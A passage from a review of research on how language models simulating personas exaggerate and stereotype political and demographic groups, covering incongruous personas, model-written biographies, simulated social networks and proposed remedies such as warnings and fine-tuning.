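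The same four models flattened nearly every group, giving less varied answers than real members did. When the researchers sorted 100 free answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because a model that predicted text perfectly would produce rare opinions as often as people write them. Later training on people's ratings may contribute as much.

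Newer evidence also supports this. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people's associations formed broad, overlapping groups, while those of GPT-4o mini and Llama formed tighter groups that were much further apart.

### Unexpected combinations of views

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous when one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. They found that 44.5 per cent of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

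The team took 60 stances on politics, race and gender from Pew surveys and attached each one to the group that usually holds it, to the opposite group and to no group. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, wrote statements from each persona's point of view. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or the opposite one, and it agreed closely with human judges on a sample. This table shows the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance:

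| Persona | Politics | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance only | 91.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Stance and the expected group | 92.5% | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Stance and the unexpected group | 75.9% | 81.2% | 78.1% |

Combining a stance with an unexpected group label caused an average loss of 9.7 percentage points, and 16.6 points in politics. The stances are the same in every row, so the loss comes from the label and not from the difficulty of the opinion. Adding the expected label hardly helps, since the stance already gives the model enough information.

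When the models failed to express the stance they were assigned, they tended to write what the group usually believes. A liberal persona that was supposed to favour military spending would argue against it. The scoring makes this pattern look neater than it is, because GPT-4 had to choose between two stances, and the opposite of an unexpected stance is always the typical one. A vague statement could therefore count as a stereotype.

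A model can also revert to its own default. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024) tested GPT-4o and ChatGPT with both party identities at once, each paired with a matching view on government services. Averaged across both orders, both models preferred Democratic traits to Republican ones, so they weren't simply following the party in the final sentence.

Both fallbacks matter for the authoritarian left and the libertarian right, which are less familiar combinations in American politics. Given the description "a left leaning authoritarian", a model may act on "left leaning" and fill in the libertarian social views that usually accompany it. The model's default also favors libertarian social views. This fits Debevc and colleagues' finding that authoritarian-left personas gave left-wing economic answers but almost random social ones.

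The libertarian right should be easier to simulate, because the default answers are already libertarian on social questions. In the same study, Gemma 3 27B's social answers were as libertarian with this persona as with none. The large shifts Bernardelle and colleagues report come from labels with more familiar pairings. To isolate the effect of an unexpected combination, a researcher could add "left leaning" to one copy of a description of an authoritarian and "right leaning" to another, then compare only the social answers.

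### Feelings, party and vote

Personas based on real survey respondents can also become caricatures when the respondents' answers are converted into sentences. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos showed in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (October 2026) how much depends on a few of these sentences. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, who had rated parties, politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "You love" that group or person, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate" them.

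The researchers first removed these feelings, then also the respondent's party, and finally the 2020 vote as well. Every version kept the respondent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", along with demographic details and the problems they considered most important. The study therefore doesn't test the effect of removing ideology.

Each persona answered questions about the two parties and then joined a simulated version of Twitter, where 500 of them could share posts and follow one another. These are the main results for GPT-4o mini:

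| Statements removed | Gap in warmth between own and opposing party | Judgements of character | Follows across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the survey | Almost uniformly partisan | Almost none |
| Feelings | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Almost none |
| Feelings and party | Below the survey | Less partisan | Close to real Twitter for Republicans |
| Feelings, party and vote | Further below | Less partisan still | Close to real Twitter for Democrats too |

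With the full description, every Democratic persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas were similarly negative about Democrats. The same general pattern appeared in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Removing the statements only from the public biographies that personas saw of one another had little effect, so the polarisation came mainly from each persona's own instructions.

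No version of the description matched all three human benchmarks, which were the survey's warmth ratings and two studies of real Twitter networks. Each statement in the description mainly affected the measure it resembled. The statements about feelings nearly repeat the warmth question, so removing them corrected the warmth ratings and little else. Party membership identifies who is on a persona's side, and removing it made the networks more realistic but left the personas too lukewarm about the parties.

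The benchmarks also describe different people. One Twitter study covered users who followed politicians in 2012. Among them, 33 per cent of liberals and 20 per cent of conservatives followed someone on the other side. The other study covered state legislators and found that 21.5 per cent of their connections crossed party lines. Even a perfect simulation of ordinary survey respondents might not match either result.

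Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records where people stand on an issue even if they never think about it, and putting that answer in a persona makes it a standing instruction. To test this, the researchers gave half the personas a love of soccer and the other half a hatred of it. Political polarisation didn't fall. Polarisation over soccer grew as the personas contained fewer political statements, which supports the idea that the remaining statements become more influential, but it never reached the level of political polarisation.

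### Detail from a model and detail from a person

Adding detail to a persona to reduce stereotyping can backfire if a language model writes the detail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four kinds of persona. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. The next added facts such as income and occupation, the third added beliefs and habits, and the last was a free-form biography. A language model supplied everything beyond the census data.

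The team generated about a million personas with six open models and had them vote in the American presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. The census personas came closest to the real results. The more of a persona the model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved, and with Llama 3.1 70B's free biographies, every state voted Democratic in 2024. The drift also appeared in 2016 and 2020, elections whose results the models had presumably seen in training. Outside politics, richer personas preferred greener cars and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

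Li and colleagues think the tone of the descriptions helps explain this. Personas with more model-written detail were more positive and more subjective, and the biographies were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", with little sign of hardship. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simpler one is that the model wrote left-wing politics into the descriptions, since their beliefs section included ideology and party. Counting the Democrats and Republicans among the personas before they voted would distinguish a bias in writing the personas from a bias in playing them.

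PersonaHub's descriptions were also written by a language model, so its personas may cluster in the libertarian left because of how that model wrote them. Researchers who use PersonaHub could mistake this for a bias in the model that plays the personas.

Detail from real people causes a different distortion. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and compared the simulated replies with the users' own replies to the same posts. One version of the prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other their biography and 30 of their tweets. With the biography and tweets, DeepSeek's replies as Republican users took the Republican side about 95 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent with the score alone. But its replies as neutral users were neutral only 13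 per cent of the time, down from 71 per cent.

The fuller prompts also produced more partisan emoji and hashtags. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's tweets as in real ones, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. All the tweets in the data were about the election, so the prompts showed users only when they were discussing politics. Tweets about football or gardening might have produced less exaggerated simulations, although the soccer experiment gives little reason to expect this.

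### Contrast and realism

Civelli and colleagues' rule selects only descriptions that make the model answer nearly every question in one quadrant's direction. A conservative persona who wants to tax the rich would score lower for that answer, as would most personas who hold an opinion from the other side. The rule therefore tends to remove the mixed opinions that make a persona resemble a real person. Because it considers only coordinates, it also can't distinguish a thoughtful extremist from a caricature.

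Experimenters still have a good reason to use such personas, because caricature raises Cohen's d. It increases the difference between two groups and reduces the spread within each. Bang and colleagues' figures for GPT-6.1-Sol imply that d for the two American parties was more than five times too high, if the difference and the spread are on the same scale.

This contrast is legitimate in a stress test. A researcher who wants to know whether a persona can change a model's hate-speech labels at all should start with strong personas, since the effect of weak ones might be too small to detect. If strong personas don't change the labels, milder ones probably won't either. If they do, the researcher has shown that an effect exists but still knows little about its size for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues similarly consider personas more justifiable when they widen the range of answers than when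 they replace people.

That defence is weaker for comparisons between left and right. Cheng and colleagues and Nudo and colleagues all found more exaggeration on the conservative side. If right-wing personas label posts differently from left-wing ones, part of the difference may come from the model caricaturing one side more heavily. A researcher could check this by also testing personas at half the distance from the centre. If the effect is still visible there, at roughly half its size, it is less likely to depend on a few cartoonish descriptions.

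### Remedies and their side effects

Giving a persona an unexpected view reduces caricature. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average exaggeration score was 0.146 for expected combinations of persona and view and 0.114 for unexpected ones. But the models followed the requested stance less often when the combination was unexpected, and their statements were slightly less varied.

The way a prompt introduces a person also affects how stereotyped the answers are. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that an interview format can reduce stereotyped output and increase variety. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" and "Black woman" with typical names, such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real group members. Names don't identify political groups nearly as well, so this method would be hard to apply to compass-based personas. Raising the temperature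 worked less well, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

Jeoung and colleagues tried warning models about stereotypes. They scored how strongly each model overweights a party's most distinctive answer. The survey data scored 17.8 on this measure. With the warning, GPT-4's score fell from 114.7 to 26.7. Llama 3 8B started below the survey figure, and its score rose from 10.8 to 16.9. A warning may help a model that exaggerates heavily, but researchers have to test it on each model.

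The most ambitious remedy is further training. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on the backstories and answers of real Pew respondents, including those with unexpected views. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on political questions rose from 13.8 to 48.4 per cent.

The training may have produced this gain mostly by replacing one uniform answer with a more popular one, rather than by predicting individuals' answers more accurately. Before training, Llama, Qwen and Mistral all scored exactly 13.8 per cent, as they would if each gave the same answer to everyone. Mistral reached 47.2 per cent after training, and Qwen's reported average and spread fit one run near 14 per cent and another near 47. On a separate set of simpler personas, the method also scored higher for exaggeration than ordinary fine-tuning,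 at 0.862 compared with 0.725.
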